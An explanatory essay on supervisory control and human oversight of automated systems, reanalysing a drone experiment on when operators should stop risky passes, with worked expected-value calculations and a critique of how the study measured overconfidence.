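# Overconfidence, the hot hand fallacy and feedback when people supervise automated systems

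## People who supervise machines, and the decision to continue or stop

People who supervise automated machines often have to choose between letting a risky operation run for one more step and ending it. For example, when a surveillance drone flies itself over a road junction to photograph traffic, its operator decides after each pass whether it should make another. Another pass may add detail to the picture, but it also carries a small chance of a crash, in which the operator would lose the aircraft and the chance to photograph the remaining junctions.

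A continue-or-stop decision is a repeated choice between taking one more risky step and ending the sequence. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) built an experiment around the drone version of this decision, with paid students at Paderborn University in Germany. They took the setting from a 2015 model by Feng and colleagues. In that model, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it, an operator mainly handles the sensors while onboard automation pilots the drone over a road network, and the operator's skill, workload and tiredness affect how well the mission goes. Protte and colleagues focused instead on the systematic errors people make when they judge chances.

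### Supervisory control

Engineers call the arrangement between the operator and the drone supervisory control. A machine carries out the task while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define the term. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares it to managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

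Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition of supervision requires the computer to run a control loop. It reads sensors, acts on the machinery and corrects errors, while the person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. A drone that holds its own course fits this definition. A looser definition also covers computers that expand a brief command into detailed actions, or condense data for a display, but don't react to the results. Their simplest example of supervision is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

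Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew manual and supervisory control side by side. In manual control, the older arrangement, the operator reads displays and works controls that act on the process. In supervisory control, a computer stands between the operator and the process. At the other extreme from manual control is full automation, where nobody has the job of changing course once the machine has started. Sheridan, in *Automation*, argued that automation had not replaced people and never would, and that the person usually complements the machine by supervising it. "Never" is a bold forecast, but much work is already divided this way.

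Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning changes the plan only slowly. The supervisor decides whether to continue or stop while monitoring, but what they have learned from earlier steps will influence the decision.

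One question Sheridan and Hennessy imagined an operator asking about a machine was "Can I push it a bit further?" They held that the operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. They also expected trust to become more accurate over time, as long as the system gave reasonable feedback. This is plausible, but much of the dispute over drone operators and their feedback is about whether it is true.

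Writers on artificial intelligence call much the same role human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. To intervene well, they say, a person needs both the understanding to see when action is needed and the means to take it. The drone operator has the means, since the drone stops when the operator chooses, but may lack the understanding.

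### In the loop and on the loop

People can supervise a machine from two positions. A person in the loop must approve each step before it happens, while a person on the loop watches a machine that proceeds by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate, because the process produces nothing without them, and the person on the loop to a switch, because they can redirect a process that would otherwise continue. The difference can look slight, and an older scale that ranks machines by their degree of automation puts the two positions at neighbouring levels. At one level the computer acts if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time.

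Singh (2025) cites the Patriot missile system in its semi-automatic mode as an example of being in the loop, because the system will not fire until an operator authorises it. One person can also hold both positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm every lane change, but the car chooses the route unless the driver overrides it.

A drone operator who has to order each further pass is in the loop. If the operator's attention lapses and they do nothing, the passes end, perhaps too early. An operator is on the loop if the drone keeps circling until someone recalls it, so the risk continues when the operator does nothing.

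People who are asked to approve a machine's actions may still do so without careful thought. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps and pause to ask for permission. After enough of these requests, users stop looking closely at what they approve. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, argue that a person who routinely approves every output supplies no oversight at all. The request must also come in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the machine has already done something irreversible, the person has only been notified and can no longer control the action.

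Organisations may move people from being in the loop to being on the loop as they grow more confident in a system. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) quotes practitioners who treat human approval as the current default, and reports that many of them expect a shift towards being on the loop. One practitioner, discussing the energy industry, would keep people in the loop at first and gradually release them as confidence grows. Choosing when to make this change is a continue-or-stop decision on a larger scale, and it depends on how much confidence a record of good results can justify.

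### Weighing one more step

Whether another step is worth taking depends on how much it could gain, how likely it is to end in a loss, how much would be lost, and what the operator has learned so far. The first three determine the step's expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a drone's next pass has an even chance of adding information worth 10 units and a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the drone, which is worth 200 units. The expected gain is 5 units and the expected loss is 4, so the operator should order the pass. As the drone collects more information, there is less left to add. Once a successful pass would add only 6 units, the expected gain falls to 3 while the expected loss is still 4, and the operator should stop.

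The future earnings lost in a crash can change the decision. If an intact drone could go on to earn another 100 units elsewhere, a crash costs 300 units and the expected loss rises to 6, so even the pass with an expected gain of 5 is no longer worth flying. An operator who counts the price of the aircraft but not its future earnings will therefore fly too long, even if they judge every probability correctly.

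Expected value is an average over many repetitions, and the operator may have only one drone. Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably give up a small expected gain to avoid a large loss. Early stopping is therefore hard to interpret, because either caution or miscalculation can lead to it.

The information an operator has already gathered determines how much another pass can add. Earlier passes may also be evidence of how often the machine crashes. If nobody knows the crash rate, a long run of safe passes is some reason to think that crashes are rare. If the operator knows the rate and it stays fixed, as in the drone experiment, earlier safe passes provide no further evidence about the risk of a crash.

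The reason is that the passes are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the probability of a crash on another. If the crash risk is 2% on every pass, the next pass carries a 2% risk whether it is the first or the eightieth. But the chance of at least one crash grows with the number of passes. The chance of surviving two passes is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The chance of at least one crash is about 18% over ten passes and about 80% over 80 passes, the most that Protte and colleagues allowed. They suspected that people would focus on the risk of a single pass and underestimate the risk of the whole series.

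If each pass independently has an even chance of improving the picture, the chance is still even after three improvements in a row. The hot hand fallacy is the belief that such a streak makes another success more likely, and the gambler's fallacy is the belief that a failure is now due.

### Open and closed loops, and kinds of feedback

In a closed loop, a person sees the result of each step before deciding on the next. In an open loop, the person chooses all the steps in advance and sees no results until the end. Protte and colleagues had one group of students work in a closed loop, seeing after every pass whether the picture had improved and whether the drone was still intact. The other group worked in an open loop and chose the number of passes for every junction before the first flight.

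Open and closed loops, which concern what the person gets to see, are easy to confuse with being in or on the loop, which concerns whether the machine needs the person's approval. The machine may have a closed loop while the person works in an open one. For example, an autopilot can correct a drone's course many times a second while the operator sees no photographs until the drone has landed.

Open loops also arise in ordinary work. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors commented on the assistant's answers, but the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, and the research team used them to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work had any effect, even after the interface was redesigned. Faas and colleagues attributed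 this to the tutors being unable to connect their interventions to any visible result. The study covered only eight tutors on one course and measured how they experienced the work, so it does not show whether more feedback would have improved their judgement.

"Feedback" covers several things. Feedback on the system's state includes the drone's position, its battery level and whether it is intact. The operator always receives a measurement of that state, which Sheridan distinguished from the true state because instruments can be wrong. Outcome feedback is information on how a step turned out, for example that the last pass sharpened the picture or ended in a crash. Feedback on the quality of the decision would be information on whether ordering the pass was sound, given what the operator knew at the time.

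Outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a decision when the risk is small. In the example above, each pass had an expected loss of 4, so the pass with an expected gain of 5 was worth ordering and the pass with an expected gain of 3 was a mistake. But either pass destroys the drone only one time in 50, so an operator who repeatedly makes that mistake will mostly see it turn out well. The closed-loop students were in this position because they saw the drone's state and the outcome of every pass, but nobody told them whether they should have flown it.

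### Why more information can leave a person worse off

A computer that calculates the best policy cannot do worse on average when it receives more information, because it can still carry out the policy it would have chosen without that information. This assumes that the computer has a correct model of the task and that getting the information uses no resources.

Suppose again that another pass has an even chance of adding 10 units and an expected loss of 4, but that the picture taken so far determines whether it adds anything. If the picture is complete, another pass adds nothing, and if it is incomplete, another pass is certain to add 10. An operator who cannot see the picture should fly, for an average gain of 1 unit. A computer with access to the picture would send the drone only when the picture is incomplete. It would gain 6 units (10 minus 4) half the time and nothing the other half,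 so access to the picture raises the average gain from 1 unit to 3.

A person may draw the wrong lesson from the same picture. An operator might take a complete picture as a sign that things are going well and fly again, but give up in discouragement after an incomplete one. That operator loses 4 units on average after a complete picture and gains nothing after an incomplete one, for an overall average of minus 2, and would have done better without seeing the picture. The example is deliberately extreme, but any habit of reading meaning into chance results can make useful information harmful.

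Too much information can also do harm. Sheridan and Hennessy recommended that a system ideally provide all the information that suits a particular decision, "but no more", because a supervisor may be unable to take in everything relevant. Mitchell and colleagues see the same difficulty with AI agents, whose records of their own work pile up faster than users can review them. The drone students received only a few simple facts after each pass, so if feedback misled them, it was because of how they interpreted it.

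Protte and colleagues concluded that frequent feedback can lead people to make poorer decisions. They expected carefully designed intermittent feedback, which arrives after several steps, to work better, but their experiment did not test it. Judging their conclusion requires knowing whether people continue for longer than the odds justify, whether streaks of success make them do so, and whether seeing each result immediately improves their decisions.

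## The drone experiment and its best stopping policy

In September 2019, Protte and colleagues drew 500 students at random from a pool of volunteers at Paderborn University and gave them five days to take part in an online experiment. They had assigned half of the students to the closed loop and half to the open loop before sending the invitations. Only 105 finished, 57 in the closed loop and 48 in the open loop. Students giving up after reading the instructions could have made the two groups slightly different, but the completion rates (23% and 19%) are close enough that this is a minor worry.

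### The task

Protte (2025), in *Behavioral Effects in Human-Machine and Human-Human Interactions*, reprints the instructions in English translation. Each student owned an imaginary drone with a camera, and the city had hired them to photograph the traffic at ten junctions. The drone flew and took pictures by itself. It got a fresh battery at each junction, enough for eight rounds, and the city paid for the batteries and for driving the drone between junctions. The student only had to decide how many rounds to fly at each junction, so the only drawback of another round was the risk of a crash.

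Each round produces one picture, and the pictures of a junction combine into a single image. The first picture always makes the image worth 25 Taler. Each later round has a 50% chance of raising the image to the next level and otherwise leaves its value unchanged. The levels are 25, 50, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 Taler. For example, if the second round succeeds, the third fails and the fourth succeeds, the image is worth 70 Taler. An image can reach 100 Taler only if all seven rounds after the first succeed, which has a probability of 1 in 128.

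After each picture, including the first at every junction, the drone has a 2% chance of crashing. A crash ends the experiment, so the student keeps the value of every picture taken so far but can't photograph the remaining junctions or sell the drone. A student whose drone survives all ten junctions also sells it for 400 Taler. The most a student can earn is 1,400 Taler (€11.67), which would take extraordinary luck.

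After each round, closed-loop students saw the result and the current value of the image. Their instructions explained that the drone sent its pictures straight to the student's laptop. Open-loop students read that they would have to take the drone apart to get at its memory chip, so they would see no results until the end.

Before starting, all participants had to answer four control questions correctly. These covered the value of the first picture, the highest possible value, the crash risk in a single round and whether a crash cancels the pay for the current junction (it doesn't). They didn't cover how likely a crash was over the whole task, or what a crash at an early junction would cost.

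The question about pay after a crash resolves a discrepancy in the dissertation. Protte writes in a summary chapter that a crash wipes out the information collected at the current junction, but according to the instructions students would keep it, and the payoff formula in the paper matches the instructions. The difference has little effect on the best decision at the last junction. If a crash did destroy the current image, a student with an image worth 50 should still fly another round, which would be worth 0.8 Taler on average instead of 2.

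Two other features of the instructions could have misled a careful reader. First, the stated aim was "the highest information value possible for each traffic node", which taken literally means flying eight rounds at every node. That is close to the worst strategy for a student's pay. Second, a table listed the possible gains by round (25 in the second, 20 in the third, 10 in the fourth and so on), although the gain depends on the level the image has reached. A drone that has failed twice can still gain 25 in its fourth round. The text explained this, but a student who relied on the table alone would have expected too little from a round that followed a failure.

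Students received one euro for every 120 Taler and collected it in cash, identifying themselves by a code so that their decisions stayed anonymous. After the drone task they also made twenty choices between a safe sum, which rose from €0 to €19, and an even chance of €30 or nothing. Protte and colleagues measured each student's attitude to risk by the point at which the student switched from the lottery to the safe sum. They paid every fifteenth participant according to one of these choices.

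### The one-step rule

To judge the students' decisions, Protte and colleagues needed to know when a student ought to stop. They used a one-step rule, which compares the expected gain of the next round with its expected loss and ignores everything later. Let σ be the current value of the image, ρ(σ) the amount that a success would add, p the chance of success, r the chance of a crash and D the price of the drone. The expected gain of another round is then p × ρ(σ), the expected loss is r × D, and the difference is

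g(σ) = p × ρ(σ) − r × D = 0.5 × ρ(σ) − 8.

The 8 is 2% of 400. The drone can crash only after the picture, so the student receives any improvement even in a round that destroys the drone. The gain therefore doesn't need to be reduced for the risk of a crash.

| Value of the image now | Added by a success | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
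| 50 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 70 | 10 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| 80 to 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | −5.5 |

Under the rule, a closed-loop student should keep flying until the image is worth 70 and then move on. This may take three rounds or all eight, depending on luck.

Open-loop students can't follow such a rule because they never see the value of the image. Protte and colleagues set a benchmark of five rounds at every junction for these students. The first round always succeeds and the next four produce two successes on average, which gives the three successes needed to reach 70.

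They knew that these rules were approximations. They wrote that the exact solution would require dynamic programming, the method of working backwards from the end, and would depend on the junction and the round as well as the image. They chose the simpler rules as a reasonable substitute because they judged that people couldn't do such a calculation. That is a fair way to model what people might do, but they also used the rules as the standard of correct behaviour. They counted a student as overconfident at every junction where the student flew further than the rules prescribed, and as underconfident wherever the student stopped sooner, so any error in the rules affects those counts.

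### When looking one step ahead is enough

A true one-step rule, which compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping, can stop too early but never too late. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop a sequence of risky steps, calls such rules "reasonably good" in general and shows how they can fail. Suppose that the reward is 1 for stopping now, 0 for stopping after one step and 2 for stopping after two. A person who looks only one step ahead sees a loss and stops with 1, although two steps would have given 2. The rule never stops too late because it continues whenever one more step followed by stopping is better than stopping now, and only then, when continuing is the right choice.

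The chapter also proves that the rule is optimal in problems with a fixed end where, once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met whatever happens next. The drone task fits this description within a single junction, because another round never lowers the value of the image and the possible gains never grow as that value rises. Once a round isn't worth its risk, no later round at that junction will be.

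This would justify "stop at 70" if there were only one junction. But a student who stops at junction 1 moves on to junction 2 with a drone that can still earn money at nine junctions before they sell it. The formula above counts a crash as a loss of 400 Taler at every junction, but an intact drone at junction 1 is worth considerably more than that. The rule therefore understates the loss from a crash in early rounds, and a student who follows it may fly the drone too long.

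### Working backwards from junction 10

Working backwards from the last junction gives the best policy. Only the sale remains after junction 10, so a crash there costs exactly 400 Taler. The one-step rule is therefore correct at that junction, and the student should stop at 70.

At junction 10, a drone that follows "stop at 70" collects 66.28 Taler of picture value on average and survives with a probability of 90.7%. An intact drone is therefore worth 66.28 + 0.907 × 400, or about 429 Taler, when it arrives there. A crash at junction 9 costs the student that whole amount, so each round at junction 9 has an expected loss of 2% of 429, which is 8.58 Taler instead of 8.

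The 66.28 is the sum of what the eight possible rounds add, each weighted by the chance that the drone flies it. The sum is simpler for a student who stops at 50. The first picture brings 25 Taler. If the drone survives, it flies a second round, which adds 0.98 × 12.5 = 12.25 on average. It flies a third only if the second neither improved the image nor ended in a crash. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, so the third round adds 0.49 × 12.25 = 6.00. Every further round adds 0.49 times as much as the one before. The total over eight rounds is 48.86 Taler, and the drone survives the junction with a probability of 94.2%.

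These figures give the value of arriving at any junction with an intact drone, where N is the value of leaving it intact:

- with "stop at 70", 66.28 + 0.9070 × N
- with "stop at 50", 48.86 + 0.9418 × N

Stopping at 70 collects more pictures than stopping at 50 but loses more drones. The two policies are equally good when N is 500, because 2% of 500 is 10, which is the expected gain of another round from an image worth 50. The student should go on to 70 if N is below 500 and stop at 50 if it is above. The following table gives the results of this calculation for each junction, using the published parameters.

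| Junction | Value of leaving it with an intact drone (Taler) | Expected loss per extra round (Taler) | Best place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 8.00 | 70 |
| 9 | 429 | 8.58 | 70 |
| 8 | 455 | 9.11 | 70 |
| 7 | 479 | 9.59 | 70 |
| 6 | 501 | 10.02 | 50 |
| 5 | 521 | 10.42 | 50 |
| 4 | 539 | 10.79 | 50 |
| 3 | 557 | 11.14 | 50 |
| 2 | 573 | 11.47 | 50 |
| 1 | 589 | 11.78 | 50 |

The best policy therefore stops at an image worth 50 at junctions 1 to 6 and at one worth 70 at junctions 7 to 10. It never stops at 25, because another round gains 12.5 on average, more than the expected loss at any junction. Another round from 70 gains only 5 on average, which is less than the expected loss at every junction, so the policy never continues from there.

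Junction 6 is nearly a tie. A student who went on to 70 there would lose about 0.04 Taler on average, which shouldn't count as a mistake. The difference is clearer at junction 1, where the true expected loss of a round is 11.78 Taler and the one-step rule's figure is 8, about a third lower. A student who has an image worth 50 there and flies again would lose nearly 2 Taler on average, although the one-step rule gives an expected gain of 2.

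The policy also changes how much the drone flies. If it doesn't crash, the drone needs an average of about three rounds to reach 50 and nearly five to reach 70, taking into account the eight-round limit. Over ten junctions, it flies about 37 rounds under the best policy and about 49 under "stop at 70" everywhere. Most of the extra rounds come early, when the drone has the most left to earn.

Protte and colleagues considered later junctions in one passage. They argued that a student with an image worth 70 should move on because the first picture at the next junction brings a certain 25 Taler at the same risk. This advice is right, but their reason doesn't support it. An extra round at one junction doesn't use up a round at the next, so the student can have both if the drone survives. Their comparison would also imply that students should leave every junction after one picture, because no later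 round has an expected gain above 12.5. The decision should depend on how much the student would lose in a crash, which depends on everything the drone could still earn.

### Why five rounds are too many in the open loop

The open-loop benchmark has a separate fault, which shows up even if a crash costs only 400 Taler. Before its fifth round at a junction, a drone has flown one round that was certain to succeed and three that each had an even chance. One drone in eight still has an image worth 25, three in eight have 50, three in eight have 70 and one in eight has 80. The expected gains of another round from these levels are 12.5, 10, 5 and 2.5, which average 7.5 Taler when weighted by the shares of drones. The round costs at least 8, so by the one-step rule of Protte and colleagues an open-loop student shouldn't fly it.

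Their argument for five rounds was wrong because it used the average number of successes. A drone has three successes on average after five rounds, but half of the drones have already reached 70 before the fifth. A closed-loop student would have stopped those drones, but the open-loop student sends every drone round again, and the gains of the drones that lag behind don't make up for the losses of those already at 70.

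In an open loop, each extra round adds less than the one before, because more of the drones have already reached levels where little remains to gain. The second round adds 12.5 Taler on average, the third 11.25, the fourth 9.375, the fifth 7.5, the sixth 5.9, the seventh 4.8 and the eighth 3.9. With a loss of 8 Taler per round, stopping after four rounds would be best.

The loss is higher than 8 at every junction but the last, so the best advance plan involves even less flying. Working backwards in the same way gives two rounds at junction 1, three at each of junctions 2 to 7 and four at each of junctions 8 to 10. The plan never calls for five rounds, and an open-loop student who followed it perfectly would have been classed as underconfident at all ten junctions.

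The closed-loop benchmark distorts the counts in the same direction, but less severely. At junctions 1 to 5, it counts students who stop at 50 as underconfident even though they are right to stop, and students who go on to 70 as correct even though they have flown too long.

### What each policy earns

The same calculations give the average pay of a student who follows any fixed policy through all ten junctions.

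| Policy | Average pay (Taler) | In euros | Chance that the drone survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with feedback | 603 | 5.03 | 47% |
| Stop at 50 everywhere | 598 | 4.99 | 55% |
| Stop at 70 everywhere | 595 | 4.96 | 38% |
| Best advance plan | 591 | 4.93 | 52% |
| Three rounds everywhere | 590 | 4.91 | 55% |
| Four rounds everywhere | 584 | 4.87 | 45% |
| Five rounds everywhere | 568 | 4.73 | 36% |
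| One round everywhere | 555 | 4.63 | 82% |
| Eight rounds everywhere | 492 | 4.10 | 20% |

The first three policies in the table need feedback, and the others work without it.

Applying "stop at 50" at all ten junctions is just as simple as the closed-loop rule that Protte and colleagues chose, and it earns slightly more. Their rule is still a good approximation, falling short of the best policy by less than 9 Taler, or about seven cents. Flying five rounds at every junction is a worse approximation, earning 23 Taler less than the best advance plan. Flying three rounds at every junction would have come within 2 Taler of that plan.

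Flying eight rounds at every junction is worse than flying only one. With eight rounds, the drone survives one time in five, and the student usually loses both the money from selling it and the pictures from several junctions. Even leaving out the sale, eight rounds bring less picture value on average than five (412 Taler versus 422), because so many drones crash before they reach the last junctions.

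The best strategy earns 603 Taler with feedback and 591 without it, so feedback is worth about 12 Taler, or ten cents. With feedback, a student who sees a lucky image early can stop and avoid risking the drone, and one who sees an unlucky image can try again. But a good plan made in advance earns almost as much. Comparing the two benchmarks of Protte and colleagues would put the value of feedback at 27 Taler, more than twice as high, because their five-round plan is a poor way to fly without feedback. The average earnings of the two groups of students differed by far more than either figure, so the value of feedback to a perfect decision-maker can't explain the gap.

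Students also had little reason to think hard, because the policies differed little in average pay. The best policy earns 93 cents more than the most reckless one in the table, and the policies from three rounds up to the best one are within 12 cents of each other. A student could reasonably decide that working out the best policy wasn't worth ten minutes with pencil and paper. An operator of a real drone would face much larger stakes and might take more care.

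Whether the drone crashes is a poor measure of how well a student chose. Even under the best policy, the drone crashes in 53% of attempts, because the policy involves about 37 rounds, each with a 2% risk of a crash. A student who took one picture at each junction would bring the drone home in four out of five attempts but earn 48 Taler less on average than under the best policy.

### What could justify a different choice

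All these figures assume a student who cares only about average pay. A student who dislikes risk has reason to stop earlier. At junction 10, the last one, flying another round from an image worth 50 gains 2 Taler on average but carries a 2% chance of losing 400. If the student treats that loss as if it were more than 500 Taler, a quarter above its actual size, they should stop at 50 even there. If they weigh losses at a little over one and a half times their actual size, they should stop after the first picture.

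The way the instructions worded the aim might also have led a student to care more about the pictures than about the sale. A student who wanted the highest total picture value over the ten junctions, and gave the 400 Taler no weight, should stop at 70 at junctions 1 to 5, stop at 80 at junctions 6 to 8 and fly all eight rounds at junctions 9 and 10. This policy, found by working backwards from a drone that is worth nothing at the end, earns about 454 Taler from pictures on average. So a misunderstanding of the aim could excuse long flights near the end. It excuses them much less at the start, where a crash also loses the pictures of all the later junctions, unless the student thought the aim was to get the best image at each junction regardless of the rest.

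Mistaken beliefs about the odds could have the same effect. If an image is worth 70 Taler at junction 10, for example, a success would add 10 and another round has an expected loss of 8. Flying on then makes sense only to a student who thinks the chance of success is above 80%, when it is really 50%. At junctions 1 to 6, the expected loss is more than 10, so another round isn't worth flying for that image even if success is certain. Once the image is worth 80, a success adds only 5, so another round isn't worth flying at any junction, even if success is certain.

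A student who flies on from 80 to improve their pay must therefore be underestimating the crash risk or what a crash would cost, even if they expect another success. At junction 10, where a crash costs exactly 400 Taler, they would have to believe the risk per round is below about 0.6% if they judge the chance of success correctly, or below 1.25% if they feel sure of success. The instructions gave the risk as 2%, and every student had to enter that number correctly before the drone took off.

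## Overconfidence, and whether flying too long shows it

Every student knew the crash risk, and many still flew their drones for longer than the risk justified. Protte and colleagues called this overconfidence, but overconfidence is a mistaken belief, and they measured only choices. People may keep flying for reasons other than overestimating their chances of avoiding a crash.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

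Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated three errors that researchers had been calling by one name.

Overestimation means rating one's own ability, performance, control or chance of success too highly. A student who got three questions right on a ten-question quiz but believes they got five has overestimated their score. Overplacement means rating oneself too highly against other people, as when a student guesses that their score was the best in the class although half the class did better. Overprecision means being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that the ranges in such studies contain the truth as little as half the time.

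These errors don't always occur together. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, and tend to underestimate it on easy tasks but think they did better than others.

Their explanation doesn't require people to be vain. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten on a quiz, finds it easy and feels they got nine. Because such feelings are unreliable, the student estimates eight. The student knows even less about how the rest of the class did, and guesses that they averaged six. If everyone in fact got nine, the student has underestimated their own score and still wrongly believes they beat the others. After an unexpectedly hard quiz, the same cautious reasoning leads students to overestimate their scores.

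Protte and colleagues chose overestimation as the kind of overconfidence that best fits the drone task. The other two kinds are barely relevant, because a student's pay didn't depend on how other students did, and the instructions stated the odds. A student who overestimates their chances believes that the next picture has more than a 50% chance of improving the image, or that the drone has less than a 2% chance of crashing.

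However, some of the evidence that led Protte and colleagues to expect overconfidence was about overplacement. In one study they cited, more than 80% of drivers considered themselves more skilful than the average driver. Moore and Healy argue that people are most likely to overplace themselves on easy tasks, where they tend to underestimate their own performance. The driver study is therefore weak evidence for predicting how students will judge a drone's chances.

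### Control and credit

Protte and colleagues suggested two reasons students might overestimate their chances. One is the illusion of control, which Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that people would feel it when a game of chance had features of a game of skill, such as competition, familiarity or a choice to make. In one experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later asked for more than $8 on average to give it up, while those who were handed one asked for about $2.

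The drone task has some of these features. The student owns the drone, chooses when it flies and supervises work that sounds skilled, but has no influence on whether a picture succeeds. Moore and Healy observed that people overestimate their control mostly when they have little of it, and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot.

However, later researchers have had trouble reproducing Langer's result. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to replicate the result in four experiments and failed each time. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either chose a number from 1 to 6 or received one at random, and then bet part of a 50-cent bonus on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average.

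Klusowski and colleagues offered other explanations for the ticket prices. Langer's tickets showed different football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. They may also have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket they had chosen themselves. And some people may think beforehand that one ticket is luckier than the rest. If they can choose, they take it and feel confident, but if they receive a ticket at random, they usually get a different one. Letting them choose would then reveal a mistaken belief they already had.

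These results make the illusion of control a doubtful explanation for the long flights, because merely having a choice seems to have little effect on how people judge their chances. The drone experiment couldn't test this explanation, since students in both groups chose their own rounds. A test would need a third group whose rounds somebody else chose, and each student would have to estimate the drone's chances.

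The other mechanism is self-serving attribution, the tendency to credit successes to oneself and blame failures on circumstances. Protte and colleagues cited an early experiment in which teachers credited their own teaching for pupils' progress but blamed the pupils for poor results. They also cited a model of financial markets in which traders become overconfident because they credit past gains too much to their own ability. A student flying a drone might similarly credit an improved image to good piloting and blame a useless one on bad weather.

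Self-serving attribution could occur during the task only in the closed loop, where students saw their results. Even there, a student could explain away a useless picture, but a crash ended the task, so an excuse for it could not influence later choices. Open-loop students had no successes to take credit for when they made their plans, so self-serving attribution can't explain why they also flew far beyond what the odds justified.

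### How far the students flew

For each student, Protte and colleagues calculated the share of junctions at which the drone flew past the benchmark, stopped short of it or matched it. The benchmark was an image worth 70 Taler in the closed loop and five rounds in the open loop. The researchers classed a student as overconfident if the drone flew past the benchmark at more than a third of the junctions, and as underconfident if it stopped short at more than a third.

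| | Closed loop | Open loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of junctions flown past the benchmark | 44% | 42% |
| Average share stopped short of it | 31% | 38% |
| Average share matching it | 25% | 20% |
| Students classed as overconfident | 29 of 56 (52%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
| Students classed as underconfident | 21 of 56 (38%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |
| Other students | 6 of 56 (11%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |

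Individual students differed widely. Seven in the closed loop and eight in the open loop flew past the benchmark at every junction, while three in each group always stopped short of it. Only five students across both groups matched it every time.

The averages give equal weight to a student who crashed at the second junction and one who completed all ten. Counting junctions instead of students gives a higher figure for the closed loop, where drones flew past the benchmark at 193 of 344 junctions, or 56%. The classes can also overlap, since a student who flew too far at four of ten junctions and stopped short at another four would meet both definitions.

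Closed-loop students who flew past the benchmark did so by an average of 2.88 rounds, compared with 1.88 for open-loop students. Protte and colleagues reported this difference as highly significant, but part of it comes from how they measured it. The battery lasted eight rounds, so an open-loop student could exceed the five-round benchmark by at most three, while a closed-loop student who reached 70 in the third round could exceed the benchmark by five.

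Calling a student overconfident may also mislead, because it suggests a lasting trait. Li (2024) compared people's confidence in forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from task to task. A student who flies a drone too long may judge other things cautiously.

### What the counts say about behaviour

Protte and colleagues considered their first hypothesis, that drone pilots generally act overconfidently with or without feedback, fully supported. They reported a practically zero probability of finding 29 overconfident students out of 56 if all students followed the benchmark. But if all students followed the benchmark, nobody would fly past it, so one overconfident student would be enough to reject that assumption. The test shows only that some students departed from the benchmark. Protte and colleagues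 got the equivalent result for underconfidence.

A better test of whether people generally fly too long is to compare how many erred in each direction. In the closed loop, 29 students were mainly too bold by the published benchmark and 21 were mainly too cautious. If boldness and caution were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about 32% of the time. In the open loop, the split was 22 to 21. The researchers' own counts therefore show no clear tendency to fly too long.

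Correcting the benchmarks reveals a tendency to fly too long. Both benchmarks were too high, so every flight that exceeded them was also longer than the best policy allows. In the open loop, even five rounds are too many at every junction, so the 20% of decisions that matched the benchmark were also too long. Adding these to the 42% that exceeded it shows that at least 62% of open-loop decisions were for too many rounds.

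Students also flew longer on average than the best strategies call for. Closed-loop students flew 5.89 rounds per junction, compared with about 3.7 for a drone that follows the best policy without crashing. Open-loop students flew 5.10, compared with 3.2 in the best advance plan.

The same correction removes some of the apparent underconfidence. Planning three rounds in the open loop, or stopping at 50 at an early junction in the closed loop, counted as underconfident even though it was better than meeting the benchmark.

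So the students tended to fly too long, and by more than the published figures suggest. The remaining question is whether they did so because they overestimated their chances.

### Why a long flight doesn't reveal a belief

Someone with no beliefs about the drone could produce many long flights. An open-loop student who picked a number from one to eight at random for each junction would choose five or more half the time. The actual students did so 62% of the time, so the range of numbers on offer explains part of the high share of long flights, but not all of it.

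To show that people overestimate their chances, researchers need to know what people think those chances are. Protte and colleagues asked students afterwards how difficult they found the task and why they flew as many rounds as they did, but not how likely they had thought a crash or an improvement was. The only probability the researchers had checked was the crash risk per round.

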